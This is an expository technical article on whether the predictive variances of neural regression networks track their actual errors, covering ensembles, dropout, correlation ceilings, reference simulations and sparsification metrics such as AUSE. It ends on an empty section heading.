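# Regularised predictive variance in neural regression: whether it tracks actual error, and how to measure it

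## Background: predictions that come with a variance

A neural network for regression predicts a number, such as a temperature, a distance or the energy of a molecule. Some of these networks also give a variance with each prediction, and its square root, the standard deviation, indicates roughly how far off the prediction may be. The variance is also a model output and can be wrong. Engineers therefore often add a variance penalty, which is a term in the training loss, or a prior, that changes the size or pattern of the variances. A penalty does not guarantee that the variance is larger where the error is larger, and it is easy to measure this relationship badly.

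Whether predicted variance tracks actual error matters a great deal in scientific simulation, where a network may replace the data it was trained on. Xiong, Wurster and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Multi-Decoder Ensemble for an Error-Aware Scene Representation Network*, trained networks of about 40 MB to stand in for a 4,096 MB simulation volume with 1,024 grid points along each side, or a little over a billion values. Such a network, usually called an implicit neural representation or scene representation network, takes the three coordinates of a point and returns the value there. It saves space only if the original is deleted, and people often do delete it after training. After that, nobody can compute the network's error. Storing the errors in advance would take as much space as keeping the volume itself.

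*REV-INR* (Saklani, Pugmire and colleagues, 2026) went further and compressed volumes of 512 MB into networks of about 247 KB, a ratio of roughly 2,100 to one. At that ratio the network is bound to get some fine structure wrong, and a user without the original data has only the variance as a possible guide to where. Until the data are deleted, whoever trains the network can compare the predicted uncertainty with the actual error at every point in the volume. This isn't possible for a network that predicts the properties of untested molecules, because there are no measured values to compare against.

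### Where the variance comes from

The most direct method is to give the network a second output. A mean-variance network returns a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each input x, and training treats the true value y as a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and that variance. The loss for one point is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), here without its constant:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\left[\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{2}+\log\sigma^{2}\right],\qquad \mu=\mu(x),\ \sigma=\sigma(x)$$

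Training requires no target values for the variance. Kendall and Gal (2017) explain in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that the two terms of the loss have opposing effects. The fraction penalises a small variance wherever the error is large. Because the logarithm penalises a large variance at every point, the network cannot lower its loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere.

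For a fixed error e, the loss is lowest when σ² = e². If the error is 2, the loss is 1.19 at the ideal variance of 4, 2.00 at a variance of 1, and 1.51 at a variance of 16, so a variance four times too small raises the loss more than one four times too large. When the network cannot distinguish the points in a group, the best variance for the group is its mean squared error. In practice, the second output is usually log σ², which keeps the variance positive and avoids a division by zero.

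If the variance is constant across all points, minimising the NLL over the mean is the same as ordinary least squares. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024) point this out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, and trace the version with a variance for each input to Nix and Weigend in 1994.

An ensemble averages its members' predictions and uses their spread as a variance. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same data, with different random initial weights and a different data order for each. They found this enough to make the members differ usefully, while training each member on its own random resample of the data made the results worse. The idea is that the data constrain the members to similar predictions in some places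 and leave them free to differ in others.

The same group tested their method on a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. A variance learned with the NLL was a better guide to predictive uncertainty than the spread of networks trained on squared error alone. They still recommend an ensemble of networks trained with the NLL, which did better than a single network, especially far from the training points.

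A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has one fixed set. Training starts from a prior, say a Gaussian centred on zero, and the data narrow it to a posterior, the set of weights that remain plausible. Drawing weights from the posterior many times and running the network with each draw gives a spread of predictions. The exact posterior is out of reach for any network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it, most often in one of two ways:

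- Dropout sampling switches off a random fraction of the neurons on each pass. Dropout began as a guard against overfitting during training; here it stays on at prediction time, so that every pass uses a different thinned network.
- Mean-field variational inference learns a separate Gaussian, with its own mean and variance, for each weight. Each prediction pass draws a fresh value for every weight.

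Dropout sampling takes less storage than an ensemble but longer to run. Saklani, Goel and colleagues (2024) compared 100 dropout passes through one network with an ensemble of ten networks in *Uncertainty-Informed Volume Visualization using Implicit Neural Representation*. On their smallest data set, the dropout network took 216 KB of storage and rebuilt the volume in 29 seconds, while the ensemble took 2,160 KB and 2.6 seconds.

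For the hurricane and combustion data, they trained with a dropout rate of 0.001 but sampled with a rate of 0.1. The spread of the predictions depends on the sampling rate, which they picked by hand, so it is hard to see why its absolute size should be meaningful, even if its pattern is. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had made a related objection in 2016, arguing that an approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, and that a dropout rate doesn't if nobody tunes it on that data.

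### Noise variance and model variance

A variance output measures noise variance, while a spread measures model variance. Noise variance (also called aleatoric) is uncertainty from noise in the data, and more data would not remove it. Model variance (epistemic) comes from not knowing which model is right, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Kendall and Gal warn that a variance output alone misses model variance, so it does not identify inputs unlike anything in the training set.

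A model can have both. Let each of M ensemble members, or each of M sampled sets of weights, return a mean μₘ(x) and a variance σₘ²(x), and write μ̄(x) for the average of the means. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x)\;+\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2$$

The first sum is the noise variance and the second is the model variance. The formula gives the variance of an equal mixture of M distributions. For example, if five members predict 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, each with a noise variance of 0.5, the average prediction is 10, the model variance is 0.4, and the total variance is 0.9. Some groups, including Xiong and colleagues, divide the sum of squared deviations by M − 1 instead of M, which would make the model variance 0.5. With five members, this makes every model variance a quarter larger, and the ranking stays the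 same as long as the number of members is fixed.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same sum and cautions that its two parts only approximate the true noise and model uncertainty. These two names fit a stored simulation especially loosely, because the target values are fixed numbers in a file with no measurement noise. A variance output trained on them must be learning something else, presumably how large the leftover error tends to be in regions of a given kind, which is what a user of the stored volume wants to know. On the billion-point volume, the variance output had a correlation of 0.49 with the error, the highest of the six methods that Xiong and colleagues compared.

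It also matters which part of the sum a paper reports. In *REV-INR*, Saklani and colleagues scored a dropout network by the NLL (lower is better), once with the noise variance alone and once with the model variance alone. On the hurricane data the noise variance scored −3.5 and the model variance 40.5, which means the model variance was far too small for at least some of the errors. On a CT scan of a foot the scores were −3.6 and 5.4. On the other four data sets the two scores were close, and the model variance scored slightly better on three of them. When a results table reports only "the uncertainty", a reader needs to know which variance it is before comparing it with another paper's.

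### Order, size and accuracy

People often conflate three questions about a model that predicts a mean and a variance: whether larger variances go with larger errors, whether the variances are the right size, and whether the mean is accurate.

To pick out the doubtful points, a user needs the stated uncertainties to rank the predictions correctly. This is usually measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the ranking of the uncertainties with the ranking of the absolute errors and equals 1 when the two agree completely.

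Calibration concerns the size of the stated variances. Among points with a stated standard deviation of 2, the squared errors should average about 4. One simple check is to divide each squared error by its stated variance and average the results over all points, which should give 1. Dai and colleagues define calibration more loosely, as the degree to which uncertainty aligns with accuracy. That definition also covers the order of the variances, so it is clearer to use "calibration" only for their size.

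Accuracy concerns the mean only. For stored volumes and images the standard measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{R^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where R is the range of the data and MSE is the mean squared error. Ten decibels more means a tenth of the mean squared error. The most accurate ensemble on the billion-point volume reached 39.48 dB, which corresponds to a typical (root mean square) error of about 1% of the range. For a sense of smaller steps, the ensemble of 2024 beat a single network by 4.8 dB on the smallest data set, and its typical error was 0.023 against 0.040.

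A model can have any one of these qualities without the other two, as three invented models show. Each predicts four points from data with a range of 100.

| Model | Absolute errors | Stated standard deviations | Rank correlation | Mean of squared error ÷ variance | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1 | 1,600 | 19.2 dB |
| B | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 10.95 at every point | undefined | 1 | 19.2 dB |
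| C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | −1 | 0.0005 | 51.2 dB |

Model A's predictions are poor and its standard deviations are 40 times too small, but they rank its errors perfectly. Model B's predictions are just as poor, and its variance is the right size on average but doesn't indicate which point has the largest error. Model C predicts very well, but its variances are far too large and rank its errors in exactly the reverse order.

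The size problem in model A is easier to repair than the order problem in B and C. Multiplying every standard deviation in A by 40 would correct the size, and someone could compute this single factor before deleting the data and store it with the network. Rescaling cannot fix the order in B or C, because multiplying all the variances by the same factor never changes their ranking. Order therefore matters most to the user of a stored volume, at least when the aim is to find the bad regions.

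Real models can also become more accurate while their variances track error less well. Li, Balla and Levine (2026), in *Error Aware Distribution Prediction for Lightweight Implicit Neural Representations*, trained networks that spread each prediction over 256 bins of possible values and took the variance of that distribution. On a fluid-mixing simulation, training on squared error gave better accuracy than a loss that rewards probability on the correct bin (33.84 dB against 31.45 dB). But its sorting score was much worse (0.0058 against 0.0022, where zero means the variances sort the points exactly as the errors do), even though the score is in units of error, which should have favoured the more accurate model.

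The results of Xiong and colleagues also show that equally accurate models can differ in how well their variance tracks error. Two versions of one ensemble, with and without a variance penalty, both reached 39.48 dB, but the correlation between variance and error was 0.29 with the penalty and 0.02 without it.

A network can have a high PSNR and still lose important features, because PSNR averages over the whole volume. In *REV-INR*, a plain network with no variance reached 60.02 dB on a volume of swirling flow, more than any of the networks with a variance, but still lost the thin bridge between two vortices. A high PSNR also doesn't guarantee that the variance will show where such errors are. The 2024 ensemble reached 57 dB on the pressure field of a simulated hurricane, yet Saklani and colleagues saw no correlation between its uncertainty map and its error map. On their smallest data set,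 the two maps largely agreed. They judged both cases by eye, from rendered images.

Even whether variance ranks points by error depends on which points are included. *When Uncertainty Fails to Localize Error* (2026), a study of CT scans reconstructed from few X-ray views, found that variance and error can match well over the whole volume but poorly inside the scanned object. This is probably because the volume includes a lot of empty space, where both are low, so distinguishing the object from the surrounding air improves the overall match.

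### Kinds of variance penalty

The logarithm in the Gaussian NLL already acts as a penalty on large variances. Researchers add four kinds of terms to this loss or to others.

Penalties on network weights, such as weight decay, keep the weights small, which limits how closely the predicted mean and variance can fit individual training points. Terms that match spread to error compare the pattern of the model variance with the pattern of the actual errors during training and add the mismatch to the loss. In a Bayesian network, priors set how widely the weights can vary before the network sees any data, and so how widely the sampled predictions scatter where data are sparse. Evidential networks produce both kinds of variance in a single pass, and their outputs include numbers that act like a count of supporting observations. Their evidence penalty multiplies the absolute error by that count,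 so it is largest when a prediction is bad and the count is high.

Some of these penalties can improve the pattern of the variances but leave their overall size to the rest of the loss. Xiong and colleagues divide the variances by their sum and the squared errors by theirs, then match the two. *REV-INR* has a term that rewards the Pearson correlation between model variance and error. Multiplying every variance by 100 changes neither term.

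## The highest correlation that a correct variance can reach

On the billion-point volume, the best of the six variances had a correlation of 0.49 with the error. In most regression problems, even a correct variance has a correlation well below 1, because it indicates how large the errors at a point tend to be, while the size of the single error at that point is partly random.

Even when predicted standard deviations are exactly right, they can rank two errors in the wrong order. If two predictions have Gaussian errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the one with the larger standard deviation has the larger absolute error about 70% of the time. That falls to 53% when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.1, and rises to 94% when one is ten times the other.

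The usual model treats every error as a random draw, scaled by the stated uncertainty:

$$\text{error}=u\,e$$

Here u is the stated standard deviation and e is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of u. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, does not specify the shape of e's distribution. The formulas below use a standard Gaussian, the common choice, unless stated otherwise.

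Under this model, a large error nearly always comes from a prediction with a large u, but a small error can come from a prediction with any u. For example, a prediction with a standard deviation of 10 has an error below 1 about 8% of the time. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) illustrates the effect with 1,000 synthetic points whose errors are drawn from exactly the stated distributions. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error is 0.49. It is zero when the uncertainties are the same but the errors all come from a single distribution.

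### The two ceilings

The Pearson correlation between |error| and u follows from a few averages. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of u over the data set, and let a be the mean of |e|, which for a Gaussian is √(2/π), or about 0.798. Since e is independent of u,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(|\text{error}|,u)=a\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[u^2]-m^2\bigr)=a\,s^2$$

The mean squared error is m² + s² and the mean absolute error is am, so

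$$\operatorname{Var}(|\text{error}|)=s^2+(1-a^2)\,m^2$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, and writing v for s/m, gives

$$r=\frac{a\,v}{\sqrt{v^2+1-a^2}}=\frac{0.798\,v}{\sqrt{v^2+0.363}}$$

The formula depends on the data only through v, which measures how much the uncertainty varies from point to point relative to its average.

The same steps work for the squared error and the variance u². The mean of e² is 1 and the mean of e⁴ is 3 for a Gaussian. If w is the standard deviation of the variances divided by their mean, then

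$$r=\frac{w}{\sqrt{2+3w^2}}$$

| Ratio (v or w) | Absolute error against standard deviation, at this v | Squared error against variance, at this w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The two ceilings for a data set are closer than they look in the two columns, because its variances vary more than its standard deviations do. For example, if log u has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, then v is 0.53, w is 1.31, and the two ceilings are 0.53 and 0.49.

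Weather forecasters have long known about the limit of 0.80. They run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the runs to forecast the error. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, credit the limit to a 1993 paper by Houtekamer and add that published correlations between spread and error generally do not exceed 0.6 to 0.7. They also report how much the spread typically varies in real forecast ensembles, with a standard deviation of log u between 0.3 and 0.5. For those values, the formula gives a ceiling between 0.36 and 0.53.

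Rank correlation has no such simple formula, and the limit of 0.80 doesn't apply to it. If the standard deviations span many orders of magnitude, the errors fall into nearly the same order as the uncertainties and the coefficient approaches 1. Over more ordinary ranges the two coefficients are similar. For Pernot's synthetic points, the Pearson formula gives 0.52 and the rank correlation is 0.49.

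Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, drew one Gaussian error for each of a series of evenly spaced standard deviations and got a rank correlation of 0.55 between the standard deviations and the absolute errors. When they kept only standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.5, a threefold range that they consider realistic for chemical data, the correlation fell to 0.31. When they used the full range and averaged 100 absolute errors at each standard deviation, it rose to 0.99. So the correlation of 0.55 falls short of 1 almost entirely because each point has only one draw.

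### Why data sets with different noise give different scores

A real model's stated uncertainty u differs from the true standard deviation of its errors, which can be written σ. If the errors are random draws with scale σ, the average absolute error at any input is aσ, and it follows that

$$\operatorname{corr}(|\text{error}|,u)=\operatorname{corr}(|\text{error}|,\sigma)\times\operatorname{corr}(\sigma,u)$$

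The correlation between |error| and σ, with v now computed from the true standard deviations, is the highest that any function of the inputs can reach, except by luck in a finite sample. Someone judging the model would like to know the correlation between σ and u, but in practice σ is unknown and only the product of the two correlations can be observed.

A model whose stated uncertainties have a correlation of 0.8 with the true standard deviations will score 0.41 on data where v is 0.5 and 0.55 on data where v is 1, although it is equally good in both cases. A worse model, with a correlation of 0.6, would also score 0.41 on the data where v is 1. Someone who saw only the two scores of 0.41 would think the models were equally good.

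If the noise is the same everywhere, v is 0 and so is the ceiling. A model that correctly gives almost the same standard deviation at every point will score about zero, just like a model whose uncertainties are random numbers. If the stated standard deviations are exactly equal, the coefficient is undefined, as it was for the invented model B. Pernot therefore excludes data sets with constant uncertainty from ranking tests.

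Choosing which points to include also changes v. If equal numbers of points have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, all correct, the ceiling is 0.45. Dropping the middle group raises it to 0.51 without any change to the model. Grimit and Mass note that forecasters can get higher correlations by considering only the days with extreme spread. This effect may partly explain why the empty space around the scanned object improved the match between variance and error in the CT volumes.

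Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, also expect a higher correlation where the spread varies more from day to day, and note that the correlation need not be high even for a perfect ensemble. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* describes this as perhaps the most serious fault of the correlation coefficient, because the coefficient mixes the reliability of the ensemble with the stability of the physical system it simulates.

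Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, measured the correlation between the spread and the error of a European forecasting centre's ensemble rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra river basin. At four lead times between one and ten days, the correlations were all between 0.33 and 0.41. They also calculated the correlations for a perfect model, by treating a randomly chosen ensemble member as the real rainfall, and these ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. At one lead time the forecasts scored 0.33 where a perfect model would have scored 0.68, and at another they scored 0.36 where it would have scored 0.49. The two raw scores are almost the same, but the first is about half of what was possible and the second is nearly three quarters.

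Comparing two models' correlations is safer when the models make nearly the same errors on the same points, because the highest correlation that a correct variance can reach is then nearly the same for both. Xiong and colleagues' two equally accurate ensembles, one with a variance penalty and one without, nearly meet this condition, so the gap between their correlations is hard to attribute to the data.

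The limit is lower for a small ensemble because its spread is only a rough estimate of the true standard deviation. Suppose that at each input the truth and the predictions of five members are all drawn from the same Gaussian, which is the best case for an ensemble. The standard deviation of the five predictions still varies by chance, so its correlation with the true standard deviation is only 0.78 when v is 0.5, and the highest expected score drops from 0.51 to 0.40. Pernot advises against plotting errors against the spread of ensembles this small for much the same reason.

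### The same ceiling in finance

Economists long argued about essentially the same problem in volatility models, which forecast the variance of tomorrow's return on a currency or a stock. The standard test measured how much of the variation in the subsequent squared returns the forecasts explained. This share, R², is the square of the Pearson correlation, and it was usually so low that some critics thought the models had little practical value.

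Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, forecast a year of daily exchange rates from October 1992 and obtained an R² of 0.047 for the German mark against the dollar and 0.026 for the yen. They calculated that R² would be 0.064 for the mark and 0.096 for the yen if their model were exactly right. With Gaussian errors, R² for such a model can't exceed one third under any settings, which is the square of the 0.577 correlation limit for squared errors in the table.

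They also simulated mark returns for which the true variance was known. The forecasts had an R² of 0.063 when compared with one squared return per day. The same forecasts had an R² of 0.483 when compared with the sum of each day's 288 squared five-minute returns, close to the 0.495 they achieved against the true variance. Someone judging a regression network can rarely repeat a measurement 288 times, but can remove much of the same noise by pooling the errors of many points with similar stated uncertainties.

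### A coefficient without a target

Pernot's 2022 chemistry paper cites work by Tynes and colleagues that reported rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 for various machine-learning data sets. Pernot calls these values rather weak, but adds that a coefficient of 1 would require a perfect predictor of the errors, which is unlikely. The whole range is compatible with correct variances. The Pearson formula, which is only a rough guide to rank correlations, gives a correct variance a correlation of 0.2 when v is about 0.16 and 0.65 when v is about 0.85.

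Without a reference value, researchers have interpreted similar correlations in opposite ways. As Rasmussen and colleagues recount, Tynes and colleagues took their range as evidence of "a useful proxy for error across all tasks examined". Another group obtained 0.52, well within that range, and warned against assuming that the order of the uncertainties closely matches the order of the errors. A third found values from −0.17 to 0.34 on a molecular data set and concluded that no method did particularly well. The negative values do indicate a problem, but 0.34 is slightly higher than the correlation Rasmussen and colleagues got from perfectly correct uncertainties that spanned a threefold range.

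Pernot argues that the coefficient alone should not be used to validate or compare models. The 2024 paper supports this with nine published data sets on the properties of materials and molecules. For each one, it simulates errors from the stated uncertainties and calculates the rank correlation between the two. These reference values ranged from 0.11 to 0.57. On a data set of perovskites, a family of crystalline materials, a ridge regression and a Gaussian process both scored 0.40. That was about what correct uncertainties would produce for the ridge regression, whose reference was 0.42, but clearly too low for the Gaussian process, whose reference was 0.50. A ridge regression on another data set scored only 0.26, but this also matched its reference closely, at 0.25.

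A score can still exceed a reference calculated from stated uncertainties. Three of the nine sets scored clearly above their references, one of them with 0.23 against a reference of 0.13. This can happen when the stated uncertainties are too similar. Suppose the true standard deviations have a v of 0.5, and a model ranks them perfectly but shrinks their differences from the average to two fifths of their true size. Its stated uncertainties then have a v of only 0.2, so the score would be 0.51 and the reference 0.25. A score well above the reference is therefore also a sign that the variances have the wrong sizes, even though their order may be excellent.

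Pernot also objects that the reference depends on the shape of e's distribution, which is usually unknown. In seven or eight of the nine sets, the errors divided by their stated uncertainties were clearly not Gaussian, mostly because of too many extreme values. Fat tails lower the ceiling. For Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, which Pernot uses as the alternative to the Gaussian, the mean of |e| is 0.75, so the limit for absolute errors falls from 0.80 to 0.75. At a v of 0.5, the ceiling falls from 0.51 to 0.45. The limit for squared errors falls further, from 0.58 to 0.41.

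Pernot concludes that, when the distribution's shape is unknown, one can only check that the coefficient is positive. That seems too strict for these nine data sets. Switching from the Gaussian to the t-distribution moved the references by only 0.01 to 0.02 and didn't change the conclusion for any data set, although Pernot attributes the agreement to chance. An uncertainty of 0.02 in the reference hardly matters when a model misses it by 0.1. The argument against comparing raw coefficients across data sets is much stronger, because the references differed between them by a factor of five.

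### Compressed volumes, where the errors are not random

All of these ceilings depend on e being random. When a network that doesn't sample its weights compresses a known volume, the target values are fixed, and so is the network's output at each point once training ends. The error is therefore a fixed function of position. A second output could in principle learn the absolute error at every point exactly, which would give a correlation of 1.

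The general formula covers the case where |error| always equals u. Then e is always +1 or −1, the mean of |e| is 1, and r is 1 for any v above zero. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, calls such a perfect error predictor an oracle and considers it very implausible when errors are random draws. Pernot also distinguishes measures that predict an error's amplitude from those that predict only its dispersion, and an oracle is the ideal predictor of amplitude. An oracle also has the lowest possible Gaussian NLL for a given set of errors.

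A small network will still not get near it. The absolute errors at a billion points contain almost as much information as the errors themselves, with only the signs missing, and a network that could store all that detail would do better to use the capacity to improve its predictions. A compact variance output presumably gives a smoother map of the errors. Errors at points with the same stated uncertainty then differ in ways that the network cannot represent, and to a user they look much like random draws. The formula may therefore still be a fair guide to the correlation that such a variance can reach. However, a larger or better-trained variance output could raise this limit, whereas no model can predict the individual draws of real measurement noise.

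This makes the correlation of 0.49 on the billion-point volume hard to judge. A smooth but otherwise correct variance would reach about 0.49 if v were 0.47 and the scaled errors were roughly Gaussian. If the typical error varies much more between the calm and turbulent parts of the volume than a v of 0.47 implies, even a smooth variance could reach a considerably higher correlation.

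## Measuring whether larger variances go with larger errors

A correlation between variance and error has to be compared with the reference value for the same data. Both are computed from a list of points, each with a stated uncertainty and an absolute error. Six points are enough to show the arithmetic, though far too few to judge a model.

| Stated uncertainty | Absolute error | Rank of uncertainty | Rank of error | Squared difference in rank, d² |
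|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient needs only the last column:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 8}{6\times 35}=0.77$$

Pearson's coefficient, which uses the values themselves, is 0.59. If the largest error were 9.0 instead of 0.90, it would fall to 0.41, because that one point would dominate the calculation. Spearman's would stay at 0.77, because the ranks would not change.

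Of the 720 possible orders of six uncertainties, 37 score 0.77 or more, so a model whose uncertainties were unrelated to its errors would do this well about 5% of the time. If the errors were Gaussian draws with exactly the stated standard deviations, the average score would be 0.52. The observed 0.77 is higher than that average, which mostly shows how much chance affects a score from six points.

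### From held-out points to a comparison

Errors are usually smaller on training points than on new points, so the measurement needs data that the network did not train on. The choice of those data can reverse the result. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023) compared four kinds of uncertainty for networks that predict the forces between atoms. A mean-variance network ranked its errors well on small molecules when the test geometries came from the same simulations as the training data. It did worst on every measure for ammonia, where the training set had 78 geometries with energies up to 5 kcal/mol and the test energies went up to 100 kcal/mol. Held-out points should therefore resemble the inputs on which people will use the model. A network that stores a volume is an exception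 to the need for held-out data, because its users mostly want the values it trained on.

The error used in the correlation should be that of the prediction the user will receive, which for an ensemble is the average of its members' predictions. The variance can be the noise variance, the model variance or their sum, as long as the choice is reported. Spearman's coefficient is the same for absolute errors against standard deviations as for squared errors against variances, because squaring positive numbers keeps their order. Pearson's coefficient can change, and for the six points, squaring both columns lowers it from 0.59 to 0.45.

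Averaging also changes the correlation between variance and error. Tan and colleagues give each structure one uncertainty, averaged over all its atoms and the three directions of force. Their silica glass structures have 699 atoms, so each structure has 2,097 force components. An average over that many errors varies much less by chance than a single error, so a correct variance can correlate much more strongly with it. Correlation coefficients computed per structure and per atom are therefore not comparable, even for the same network.

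Pernot recommends Spearman's coefficient over Pearson's because it works for curved relationships and is less sensitive to outliers. It doesn't change when all the variances are rescaled. Tan and colleagues warn that a method which always gives low uncertainties to points with large errors can still get a high coefficient.

They also report the ROC-AUC, which splits the points into high and low errors. It is the chance that a random high-error point has a larger uncertainty than a random low-error point, so guessing gives 0.5. If errors of 0.30 and above count as high in the six-point example, the high-error point has the larger uncertainty in 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives 0.78. This measure suits a user who only wants to catch errors above some limit, but like Spearman's coefficient, it ignores the size of the variances.

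A scatter plot can reveal problems that neither number shows. On the small molecules, the evidential network had the best rank correlation of the four methods, yet its plot showed two separate tiers of points, with uncertainties spread over eight orders of magnitude. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, suggests plotting the signed errors against the uncertainties and adding running lines that enclose 95% of the errors. If the uncertainties are right, these lines fan out close to plus and minus twice the stated uncertainty. If the lines are flat, the spread of the errors does not depend on the uncertainties.

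The bootstrap gives an interval for the score. It draws n points at random with replacement from the n test points, keeping each error with its own uncertainty, and recomputes the coefficient. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the values gives a simple interval. Pernot uses a version that also corrects for bias and skew. On one data set of 2,040 points, that interval extends about 0.04 either side of the score, and on another of 13,885 points about 0.016. If the width scales with one over the square root of n, the interval for a test set of 100 points would extend nearly 0.2 either side, enough to hide most differences between models. To compare two models on the same test set, it is better to draw the same points for both and bootstrap the difference between their scores, because much of the sampling variation is common to both.

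The reference comes from simulation, and Pernot's recipe for it is short:

1. Keep the model's stated uncertainties and discard its errors.
2. Multiply each uncertainty by a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1, which gives one artificial error per point.
3. Compute the coefficient for the artificial errors.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times and take the average.
5. Do it all again with a heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with six degrees of freedom.

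An ordinary t-distribution with six degrees of freedom has a variance of 1.5, so the draws need dividing by about 1.22 to give them unit variance. This doesn't change a correlation, but it does change any statistic that depends on the size of the errors. Under Pernot's rule, if the two averages differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, the statistic is too sensitive to the shape of the errors to be used for validation when that shape is unknown. With 10,000 repeats that uncertainty is tiny, so rank correlation fails the test. A more lenient check is whether the verdict is the same with both references.

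The last step is to see whether the reference lies inside the bootstrap interval. These are five of Pernot's nine data sets:

| Data and model | Score | 95% interval | Gaussian reference | Student's t reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perovskites, ridge regression | 0.40 | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Perovskites, Gaussian process | 0.40 | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Diffusion in solids, Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
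| Diffusion in solids, random forest | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Molecular energies, neural network ensemble | 0.31 | 0.30 to 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Only the first model passes. The ensemble misses its reference by 0.04 to 0.06, which could be chance on a few hundred points but is a clear failure on 13,885. The random forest scores above both references, which suggests that its uncertainties are well ordered but too similar. Earlier work, including Pernot's, compared the score with the scatter of the simulated values and treated the score as exact. The two methods lead to similar conclusions for rank correlation, but for other statistics the scatter depends heavily on the chosen distribution.

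### Removing the most uncertain points

A sparsification curve shows what a user would gain by acting on the uncertainties. To draw one, remove the most uncertain point, average the absolute errors of the points that remain, and repeat. The usual reference is the oracle curve, which comes from removing the largest errors first. No other order can give a lower curve. For the six points:

| Points removed | Mean error, most uncertain removed first | Mean error, largest errors removed first | Gap |
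|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.200 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |

The most uncertain point has an error of only 0.35, so removing it barely lowers the average error. Removing the next point, which has an error of 0.90, nearly halves the average. The curve then rises between the third and fourth removals, because the point with an uncertainty of 0.3 has a smaller error than the point with an uncertainty of 0.2.

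AUSE is the area between the two curves. Ilg and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in words only. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, wrote it as a formula:

$$\text{AUSE}=\int_0^1\frac{M_u(\alpha)-M_o(\alpha)}{M(0)}\,d\alpha$$

Here M_u(α) is the mean absolute error after removing the fraction α of points with the largest uncertainties, M_o(α) is the mean absolute error after removing the same fraction with the largest errors, and M(0) is the mean absolute error of all the points. In the example, the six gaps average 0.041, and dividing by 0.317 gives an AUSE of about 0.13.

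Papers compute AUSE differently, so two published values are comparable only if their definitions match. Some papers leave out the division, as in the sorting scores of Li and colleagues, and then a more accurate model gets a lower AUSE for an equally good order. Some use the root mean square error instead of the mean absolute error. Others divide by the AUSE of a random order, so that a perfect order scores 0 and one no better than random scores 1. In the example, a random order would leave the average error at 0.317 throughout and so have an AUSE of 0.52, which makes the normalised score 0.25.

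AUSE and Spearman's coefficient are sensitive to different mistakes. Changing the error of 0.90 to 9.0 leaves Spearman's coefficient at 0.77 but raises AUSE from 0.13 to 0.19, because the worst point is not removed first and now adds more to the remaining error. AUSE therefore suits a user who is mainly worried about a few very large errors. Spearman's coefficient gives the same weight to misordering two tiny errors as to misordering two huge ones.

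The curve holds more information than either number. For the Gaussian process on the diffusion data, which had a rank correlation of 0.04, Pernot found that the curve stayed flat as the most uncertain 10% of points were removed, and fluctuated without falling after about 65%. For the Gaussian process on the perovskites, the curve dropped suddenly to zero near the end because of a cluster of points with errors below 0.00000001. An earlier analysis had missed this cluster because it averaged the data in 15 bins. Errors that small should be investigated separately, and a single coefficient would not have revealed them.

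### The dispute over the reference curve

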